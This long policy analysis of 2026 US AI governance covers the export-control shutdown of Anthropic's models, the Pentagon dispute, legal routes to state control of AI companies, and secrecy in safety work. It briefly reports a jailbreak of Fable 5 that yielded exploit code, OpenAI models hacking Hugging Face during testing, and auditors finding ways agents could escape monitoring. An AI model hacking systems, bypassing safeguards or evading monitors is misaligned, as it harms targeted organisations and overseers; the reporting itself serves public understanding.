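CSIS called the order light-touch and doubted it would change what companies did. Most large developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, test their models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein made a related point about the May draft, arguing that a voluntary scheme should be the minimum but was the most this administration would accept.

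The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists practical gaps in the new order. Developers may decline to take part, the review may be too short to find the dangers, and agencies get no new money for the work. It also describes a shift from AI safety to AI security, which means protecting systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The 2023 order, which Trump had revoked, covered both. The shift could matter a great deal for safety work, because a model that deceived its operators but hacked no better than older models would fall outside the new order.

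On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or substantially change a system that troops depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, and exceptions can last at most a year. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, and for partnerships in which security agencies help willing companies with joint testing, threat intelligence and staff vetting.

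President Trump's national security memorandum on AI describes the technology as something the nation must not lose, threatened by foreign rivals and by suppliers that might switch off their products. The concern about suppliers followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials disagree about how much has changed. Vinh Nguyen, who led the NSA's work on responsible AI, writes that the Biden administration routed testing through a civilian standards body, while the new policy moves it into the security agencies. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change.

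*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a briefing from Fudan University in China, took the more dramatic view of the memorandum. Nguyen's reading fits the text better on testing, though CAISI kept examining models in the following weeks. Didier Bigo would expect routine tools like the vetting and contract clauses to matter more than speeches.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5, which anyone could use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. According to *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had shown the model to the government beforehand and worked with officials to reduce the risks. This was roughly what the government had requested in an order a week earlier.

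Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it, effective immediately, to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

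Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. It said it would obey, but that no leading company could release a new model if the government treated every narrow gap in a model's safeguards this way. It later tested older and weaker models, including one from a Chinese rival, and found they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has not published evidence against it.

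Officials gave a different account. The administration said that Amazon had raised its concerns and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm or deny the report about Jassy. He said "It wasn't based on a phone call" and pointed to the government's own risk assessment (S&P Global, 2026).

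The government then eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed an approved list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. It said CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of any serious misuse, and computing power for joint research.

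This was the closest case to full securitization in 2026. Lutnick named the threat, and the only audience he needed was the company that had to obey and any colleagues who had agreed to the letter. Congress did not vote on the letter, and the public learned of it from Anthropic. The government gave the company neither written reasons nor time to answer. Kessler told the hearing that Commerce had not consulted other departments in the usual way. He said it had not needed to, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve a letter like this one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, also questioned the bureau's approach.

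If Kessler is right about procedure, the government set aside normal practice without breaking any rule, much as governments did with the airport waiting zones that Tugba Basaran studied. But here it is far from clear that the law gave Commerce the power it used.

### Is an answer from a model an export?

Export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler's bureau, can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for something it could previously sell freely. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the government had used export controls for chips and computing equipment, but never before to restrict foreigners' access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also calls the step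 unprecedented.

Anthropic's customers send questions to a computer that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, and answers come back. They never receive the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone could use to run the model. The case would have been simpler if Anthropic had been sending weights abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether exchanging questions and answers exports anything.

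One of the government's theories rests on the old "deemed export" rule. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses a border. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that briefly seeing an item, or merely having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. On that reading, a foreign Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology, while a customer typing questions does not.

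Commerce could answer that a customer can extract the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay replies that software raises the same problem. Programs reach customers as machine-readable object code, which a determined engineer can partly turn back into source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. This is a good argument, but it depends on distillation being as laborious as reverse engineering. If rivals can easily copy much of a model's ability, the comparison is weaker, and Congress would have a stronger reason to change the law.

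Other parts of the letter also fit the law badly. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national, so a Canadian programmer lost access too. The models were also not on the government's list of controlled items. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have added model weights to the list, but Trump's officials withdrew it in May 2025. Sanctions law may not have worked either, because it does not allow the government to block "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such.

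No court has settled the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that Lutnick's letter of 26 June still used the language of deemed exports. Commerce dropped the restriction but could use the same legal theory again.

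On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover installing a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would also exempt technology that is already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

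China also acted through a published draft, and no particular alarm seems to have prompted it. This was closer to ordinary regulation than the June letter was, but until there is a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### A break-in and an unpublished framework

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It happened during a test of the models' hacking abilities with weaker safeguards than usual. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). It also gave Hugging Face's staff special access to its models to help them improve their defences (Al Jazeera, *How are companies,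 governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*). There were new calls for curbs on AI (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake*), but no shutdown like the one in June.

The contrast seems odd, because the government closed down two models in June over possible misuse, while the two models in July had actually attacked a company. The law probably explains part of it. Export controls keep technology away from foreigners and do little about a model that misbehaves in its own developer's tests. The executive order did not fit either, because its 30-day review comes shortly before release, and a company may test a model for months before that. OpenAI had also reported the incident itself and could describe it as an accident under investigation. Anthropic was already quarrelling with the Pentagon, and Rasser writes that an observer could reasonably suspect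 personal animosity in the June decision, although his argument does not depend on it.

The order had given agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The administration finished it in August but did not publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because a British government institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The text of the order contradicts this, and companies can still say no, but they have to consider what might follow. Kessler had told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path. HSF Kramer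 had already wondered how voluntary the review really was after June.

### Auditors and an intelligence chief

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. In the accord's name, "Super Intelligence" means AI in general, because Trump had just told federal agencies to use the term that way, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The companies' commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them binding.

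Nobody in this account declared an emergency or suspended a rule. Olaf Corry would call audits and board reviews risk politics. But on 4 October Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton in charge of it. As director of national intelligence, Clayton oversees the country's spy agencies, and a civilian regulator would have been the more obvious choice to supervise audits. The government used the language of risk but put a security official in charge, the combination Aanonsen and Knudsen found in British and American programmes before AI.

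The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and they agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), published on 6 December, also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. These are the first firm deadlines under the accord, but a company that misses one faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, as firms do for their accounts. Outside examination can still be useful on those terms. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents with the company's permission and found several ways an agent could escape notice.

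### How far did securitization go?

CSIS's title says that accelerationists, people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, "still rule the roost". The shutdown ten days after the order made that look too confident, but much of the later evidence supports it. The government reversed the June letter within three weeks. It relied on CAISI, a civilian body, to test Anthropic's safeguards, and in the autumn it turned to private auditors. Trump's public statements also show that he has not accepted that AI threatens the nation's survival. Two weeks before signing the accord, he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg's *Trump warns against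 robust regulations* (2026) reported.

The officials under him behaved differently. By December the NSA director had the power to label models by a secret standard, an intelligence chief led the government's task force, and Anthropic had promised early access to its models and a share of its computing power. Most of this followed alarms and happened without a vote in Congress. Anton Leicht predicted that officials would demand something sweeping after each scare and then keep a milder version, which fits June fairly well. The ratchet effect suggests that some of these arrangements will outlast the alarm, but six months is far too short to test this.

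Almost all of this concerned hacking. The letter, the benchmark and the bank meeting were about what people might do with a model, and the one incident in which models acted on their own produced the mildest reaction. If this pattern holds generally, security agencies will respond quickly to misuse by foreigners and criminals and leave loss of human control largely to the companies. The evidence that it does is thin, because it comes from one country in one year, under an administration that Frazier and Rozenshtein accuse of making AI policy by telephone.

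A disaster would also bring in audiences that played little part in 2026. Lutnick shut down two models without a vote, but he relied on powers meant for other purposes. The members of Congress who complained about his letter were in no hurry to give him better powers, though they might be after mass deaths. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May that, without a settled process, the country would have only what a White House "under immense political pressure can cook up in short order". In June, a disputed finding about one model's safeguards was enough to bring about a worldwide shutdown in about a day.

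## How could a government take control of AI companies after a disaster?

An American president could control much of what an AI company does without owning it, through existing powers over contracts, exports and industrial production. Taking over the company itself would probably require an Act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without Congress's approval, even during the Korean War. After an AI disaster, officials would therefore probably start with the lighter powers and add heavier ones if those failed.

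### Contracts and blacklists

A government department can set conditions on what it buys without an emergency. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". After a disaster, a department could use contracts in the same way to demand stricter safety tests or early access to new models. Suppliers can turn a contract down, so this works best on companies that depend on government business.

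Two laws also let the government declare a supplier a risk. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude a company from the Pentagon's national-security computer systems because an adversary might use its products to spy on or sabotage them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, state in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and notify Congress. The law gives no power over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A 2018 law lets the head of any agency take similar steps to protect that agency's systems. In urgent cases, the agency can act before the supplier can reply.

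### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon had asked the company to drop all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets on their own.

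Anthropic says it was warning a customer about the limits of its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that Congress had written surveillance law without AI in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth held that the military decides how to fight within the law and that no supplier may veto a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its rules. He also accused the company of turning hostile in the press during the negotiations.

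On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if Anthropic refused, the government would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to declare its services essential and compel it to provide them. Amodei refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. The formal supply-chain-risk designations followed within days, but on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

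Anthropic sued in two courts because the designations rested on different laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first and had exceeded its powers under the 2010 law. Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, showed that the company could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, but Lin found no real basis for that fear. She granted a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026) replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier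 reserves control over lawful uses.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but Lin's ruling still stops it from forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on anything else. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because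 it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

After a disaster, the reasoning behind the September ruling could affect many AI companies besides Anthropic. At a hearing in May, Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI could help justify treating Claude as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. If unpredictability and distrust are enough, the Pentagon could designate almost any AI developer, and a disaster caused by a misbehaving model would make distrust easy to defend. Judges also tend to defer more to the government in a crisis. In April, during the war with Iran, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and described the harm to Anthropic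 as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The dispute matters for safety because Anthropic had defended its two restrictions partly on the grounds that its models were unreliable. Nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on the military, and Congress could address Hegseth's complaint about a private veto by putting such limits into law. Until it does, a company that keeps a restriction the government dislikes takes a serious financial risk. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

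### Licences, priority orders and emergencies

Export licensing, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's newest models in June, can affect any company with foreign customers, whether or not it sells to the government. It was not designed to control use by Americans, and no court has decided whether it covers using a model over the internet. But a company would find it harder to stop the department in court than most other agencies, because the 2018 export-control statute exempts most of the department's export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies.

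The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the government more control over a company's operations. It lets the president make businesses put government orders ahead of others, and lets the government fund new production through loans and purchases. It also lets officials demand information from industry, a power President Joe Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters. The president must find that an order is needed for national defence, but the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an order responding to an AI attack on the power network would easily qualify. The president could then require data-centre owners to serve a government AI project first, or to reserve computing power for testing the model that had failed.

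The Act is still weaker than its reputation suggests. The original version allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress must also keep renewing most of the remaining powers. They lapsed temporarily in the autumn of 2025, and the extension Congress passed that December ran only to 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years but attach new conditions to priority orders. Government regulations also let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. It is unclear whether a company's ban on using its products in autonomous weapons is such a term, and no court had to decide, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use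 the Act.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can freeze foreigners' property and block dealings with them. In January 2021, Trump used the Act to order rules that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. After an attack by a hostile state, a president could also confiscate the property of the foreigners responsible. The Act would not let the president confiscate an American AI company, and it would be of little use after an accident with no foreign cause.

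### Why Truman lost the steel mills

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. He argued that a stoppage would endanger American troops in Korea. The companies sued, while their managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and he found no such power in either. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

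Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence since. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, weakest when Congress opposes it, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. A president who seized an AI company after a disaster would probably argue that Congress had never considered such a case. The company could reply that Congress once granted a general power to requisition property and then let it expire.

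The ruling protects owners from seizure but does much less to protect them from lighter pressure. Judge Lin applied it when she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to make every agency drop its products, though she accepted most of the company's other claims. Congress has also left presidents one narrow power of seizure in the Selective Service Act, the military conscription law. A president can take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces. A court might well doubt that this covers a general-purpose AI model.

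If a disaster killed thousands of people, Congress might quickly pass a broader law. In July 2008 it gave a regulator new powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two struggling mortgage companies, and less than six weeks later the government took control of both. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and the leading AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

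The government can instead buy shares if the owners agree. It took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in AI companies, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Buying control of an AI company would be much easier if lawsuits after a disaster had brought it close to bankruptcy. The United States acquired about 60 per cent of General Motors in 2009, when the carmaker could not survive without public money.

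### Control without ownership

Some writers on AI policy think the government is unlikely to seize AI companies because it doesn't need to. They expect soft nationalization, a gradual increase in state control over companies that remain in private hands. Full nationalization would mean separating AI laboratories from companies as large as Google and Microsoft, and it would end the competition that American officials credit for their country's lead. The government could get most of what it wanted by placing inspectors in the laboratories, requiring security clearances for staff, or requiring companies to get approval for large training runs.

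The Cairo Review describes a government gaining control of AI companies in stages. Officials first use testing and reports to learn what companies are building. They then gain a say over who may use a model and whether the company can release it. After that, companies take on classified work and come to depend on the government for chips and electricity. According to the Cairo Review, a takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. It lists four events that could speed up the process: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a training run that officials hear about too late, military dependence on commercial AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. A single disaster might reveal the first two at once.

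A government may gain some control without leaving a legal trace. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a LessWrong essay, describes a scenario in which officials visit each leading company and politely ask to follow its progress. They would say that nothing was official and that everyone would prefer to keep it that way. The companies would know which laws the government could use if they refused. Judges can't easily review such an arrangement because there is no order to challenge.

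The soft nationalization thesis fits the events of 2026 well, but it is hard to disprove because almost any regulation can count as a step towards state control. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors, yet nobody calls them nationalized. A better test is whether a company can still refuse the government's demands. Anthropic refused in February and kept its two restrictions, though it lost its Pentagon business, but in June it had to withdraw its models.

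### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something closer to the Manhattan Project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 officials would see that AI was about to decide the balance of military power. They would then gather the best researchers from several companies in secure facilities under government direction. He called this "The Project" and argued that private companies could not protect the technology from Chinese spies and should not control it on their own.

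In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The commission mainly wanted speed, and it suggested long contracts with AI and data-centre companies, which could leave those companies privately owned.

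The simplest safety argument for a single project is that it reduces the number of developers. If five companies each run an independent 5 per cent risk of losing control of a powerful system, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project that is just as careful. A single project could also stop to investigate a strange result without losing customers to a domestic competitor, and the LessWrong essay argues that governments are usually more patient than companies. But merging the companies reduces the risk much less if they all use similar methods and would make the same mistake, because their risks are then not independent. If the new project is more rushed than the companies were, it could be more dangerous than all five together.

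Model weights might also be safer in one place, where intelligence agencies could help protect them. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought were unsure, because a single project would have less to guard but would attract more determined spies than a commercial laboratory does. The Manhattan Project had armed guards and strict secrecy, but Soviet agents still stole the design of the plutonium bomb.

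Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. When several companies have similar systems, none has unmatched abilities, customers can switch, and employees can leave if they think their company is being reckless. Under a single project, a small group of officials would control the most powerful AI in the Western world, and outsiders would have no comparable system for checking the project's claims or resisting misuse of its AI. Courts and Congress could still restrain the officials in principle, but would depend on them for information.

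Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a different objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. Supporters of a national race usually assume that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, China would know it too and would have a strong reason to sabotage the American project or even attack before it succeeded. Racing would also leave less time to make sure people could control the system, and the winning government might become too powerful for its own democracy to restrain. They conclude that the assumptions used to justify the race are reasons against it. This argument is strong against anyone who expects a decisive advantage but weaker against someone who wants a single project purely for safety, although China might not believe that this was its purpose.

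If spies stole a model's weights and a hostile state used them in an attack, the case for a single guarded project would look much stronger, and so would the case for racing. If a company lost control of its own system, people would more readily accept the argument for fewer developers. A failure inside a government project would weaken the case for centralizing development, if the public learned of it.

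### Public ownership and the objection to it

Calls for public ownership in the autumn of 2026 came from people who wanted to take power away from the owners of AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it in a column on the news site Zeteo on 30 October. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) answered readers who had taken the column for a proposal to rescue the companies. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men and calls its control a question of sovereignty. To show that they can't be trusted with it, he cites a draft bill from Anthropic that, on his reading, would let regulators block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. He wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying.

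The Act no longer lets the government seize property, and the Constitution bars taking it without compensation. Ackerman also objects to the companies' growing role in what he calls the Security State, but the Act is a defence law that gives its powers to the president, so using it could give the officials he distrusts more control over AI. Some interest in nationalization comes from the right as well. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and interprets this as contingency planning.

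Supporters of free markets object to forms of control much milder than public ownership. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy, stretching the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. Public ownership would also remove competitors who have a commercial reason to expose one another's failures.

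A disaster would help supporters of public ownership at first, because they could point to victims and to a company that had profited from the product. Their case would be weaker if officials had tested the model and raised no objection. Ownership alone is also a poor guide to safety, since serious nuclear accidents happened both at Three Mile Island, which a private company ran, and at Chernobyl, which the Soviet state ran.

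Grabow's complaint that the idea of national defence has been stretched would persuade fewer people after an attack that cut power to several hospitals. Free-market critics would then do better to argue about how long government control should last, citing the ratchet effect. They could propose that any emergency control end on a fixed date unless Congress voted to extend it. If a foreign government had carried out the attack, they could add that seizing American companies would punish the wrong people.

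Ackerman's distinction between a confiscation and a bailout might also be harder to draw after a disaster. A company facing thousands of lawsuits might have no money to pay the victims. A government that took over the company would come under pressure to pay them itself, and the owners might be glad to be rid of it.

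## What do secrecy and security clearances do to safety work?

Secrecy usually makes safety work worse because fewer people can find mistakes or learn from them. It can also keep a dangerous tool away from people who would use it to kill. But the information that needs protecting often differs from what safety work needs. A spy wants an AI model's weights, while a safety researcher at another company mostly needs to know how the model failed. If a government classified everything after a disaster, it would hide the details of the failure along with the weights.

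### How secrecy hides mistakes

Scientists normally catch errors by publishing, so that specialists anywhere can check the work. On a secret project, only a few people with clearances can review it, and perhaps none of them knows the exact field. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of a history of American government secrecy, concludes that classified reports may contain more errors than open ones. The chapter argues this without measuring it, since errors are hard to count in documents that outsiders cannot read.

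People with clearances may not be able to check each other either. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, let each worker know only what the job required. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002) recounts, but doubts, a story of a near miss at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Enough enriched uranium in solution can start a chain reaction and kill people nearby. The chemist Harold Urey told senators in 1945 that the plant's staff learned of this danger only because a scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory happened to visit. According to Quist, the staff apparently knew of the hazard already, and later measurements showed that their original equipment would have been safe, though the visitor did persuade them to adopt a larger safety margin.

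Some scientists broke the rules. The physicist Leo Szilard told the same senators that colleagues used to come to his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know. He also claimed that the rules had delayed the bomb by many months. Secrecy slows the people looking for faults as well as the people building the system, which is a drawback even for someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast and might welcome a delay.

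Outsiders also have trouble challenging an official who claims to know something they don't. Quist thinks that unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to make the public lose trust in the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that the June executive order on AI has the NSA director both set the secret standard and apply it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

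### The case for keeping secrets

In early 1940, Szilard and other physicists in the United States began to withhold papers on uranium fission because they feared that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. Niels Bohr had argued against them the year before, insisting that secrecy must never enter physics. One of the withheld results showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it. Quist thinks German research would probably have gone much better if they had seen the American result. The Americans went on sharing their results privately, so other experts could still check them.

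Secrecy about basic science rarely works for long. In the spring of 1939, groups in three countries worked out roughly how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, within weeks of each other. A Soviet physicist later noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus, and guessed that the work had become secret.

The case for protecting model weights is stronger, because a thief who copies them gets the finished product and can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall or repair the stolen copy. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that on the current course China will in effect get its leading AI from laboratories in San Francisco and London. Protecting weights from a determined foreign government would take unprecedented security, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being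 Stolen?* (2025). Companies probably can't achieve that without help from intelligence agencies.

Some safety findings are dangerous too. A paper explaining exactly how to make a model help with a biological weapon would be useful to a terrorist, so it would be sensible to tell the developers first and the public later, if at all. But a report that a model had deceived its testers would usually reveal much less about how to build the model.

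### The warning from Leningrad

The Soviet RBMK reactors show what can happen when a warning does not reach the people who need it. In an RBMK, water cools the uranium fuel, while graphite keeps the chain reaction going. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that drive the reaction, so if too much of it boils into steam, the reaction can speed up and make still more steam. Operators limit the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

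The ministry responsible for the reactor's design also made the country's nuclear weapons. Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was one of its divisions.

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The Ukrainian historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call it the largest accident before Chernobyl and a precursor to it. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, but a ministry commission understood that the design was at fault and in May 1976 recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown. The people in charge of running the other RBMK reactors did not learn the real cause. This account comes from the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, a report by the agency's safety advisers that includes the findings of a later Soviet commission.

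The other plants did receive a new rule that operators had to shut the reactor down if fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods remained in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and at other plants thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. INSAG also found that many operators believed this. They did not know that with few rods in the core, steam would speed up the reaction much more strongly and the emergency shutdown might fail. People are more likely to bend a rule when they don't know what it protects them from.

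In late 1983, engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl found a second flaw. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached below it. When operators fully withdrew the rod, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with water beneath it. When the rod went back in, the graphite pushed that water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the reactor's power. The designers told every RBMK plant that they would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but they never imposed the limit and apparently forgot about it.

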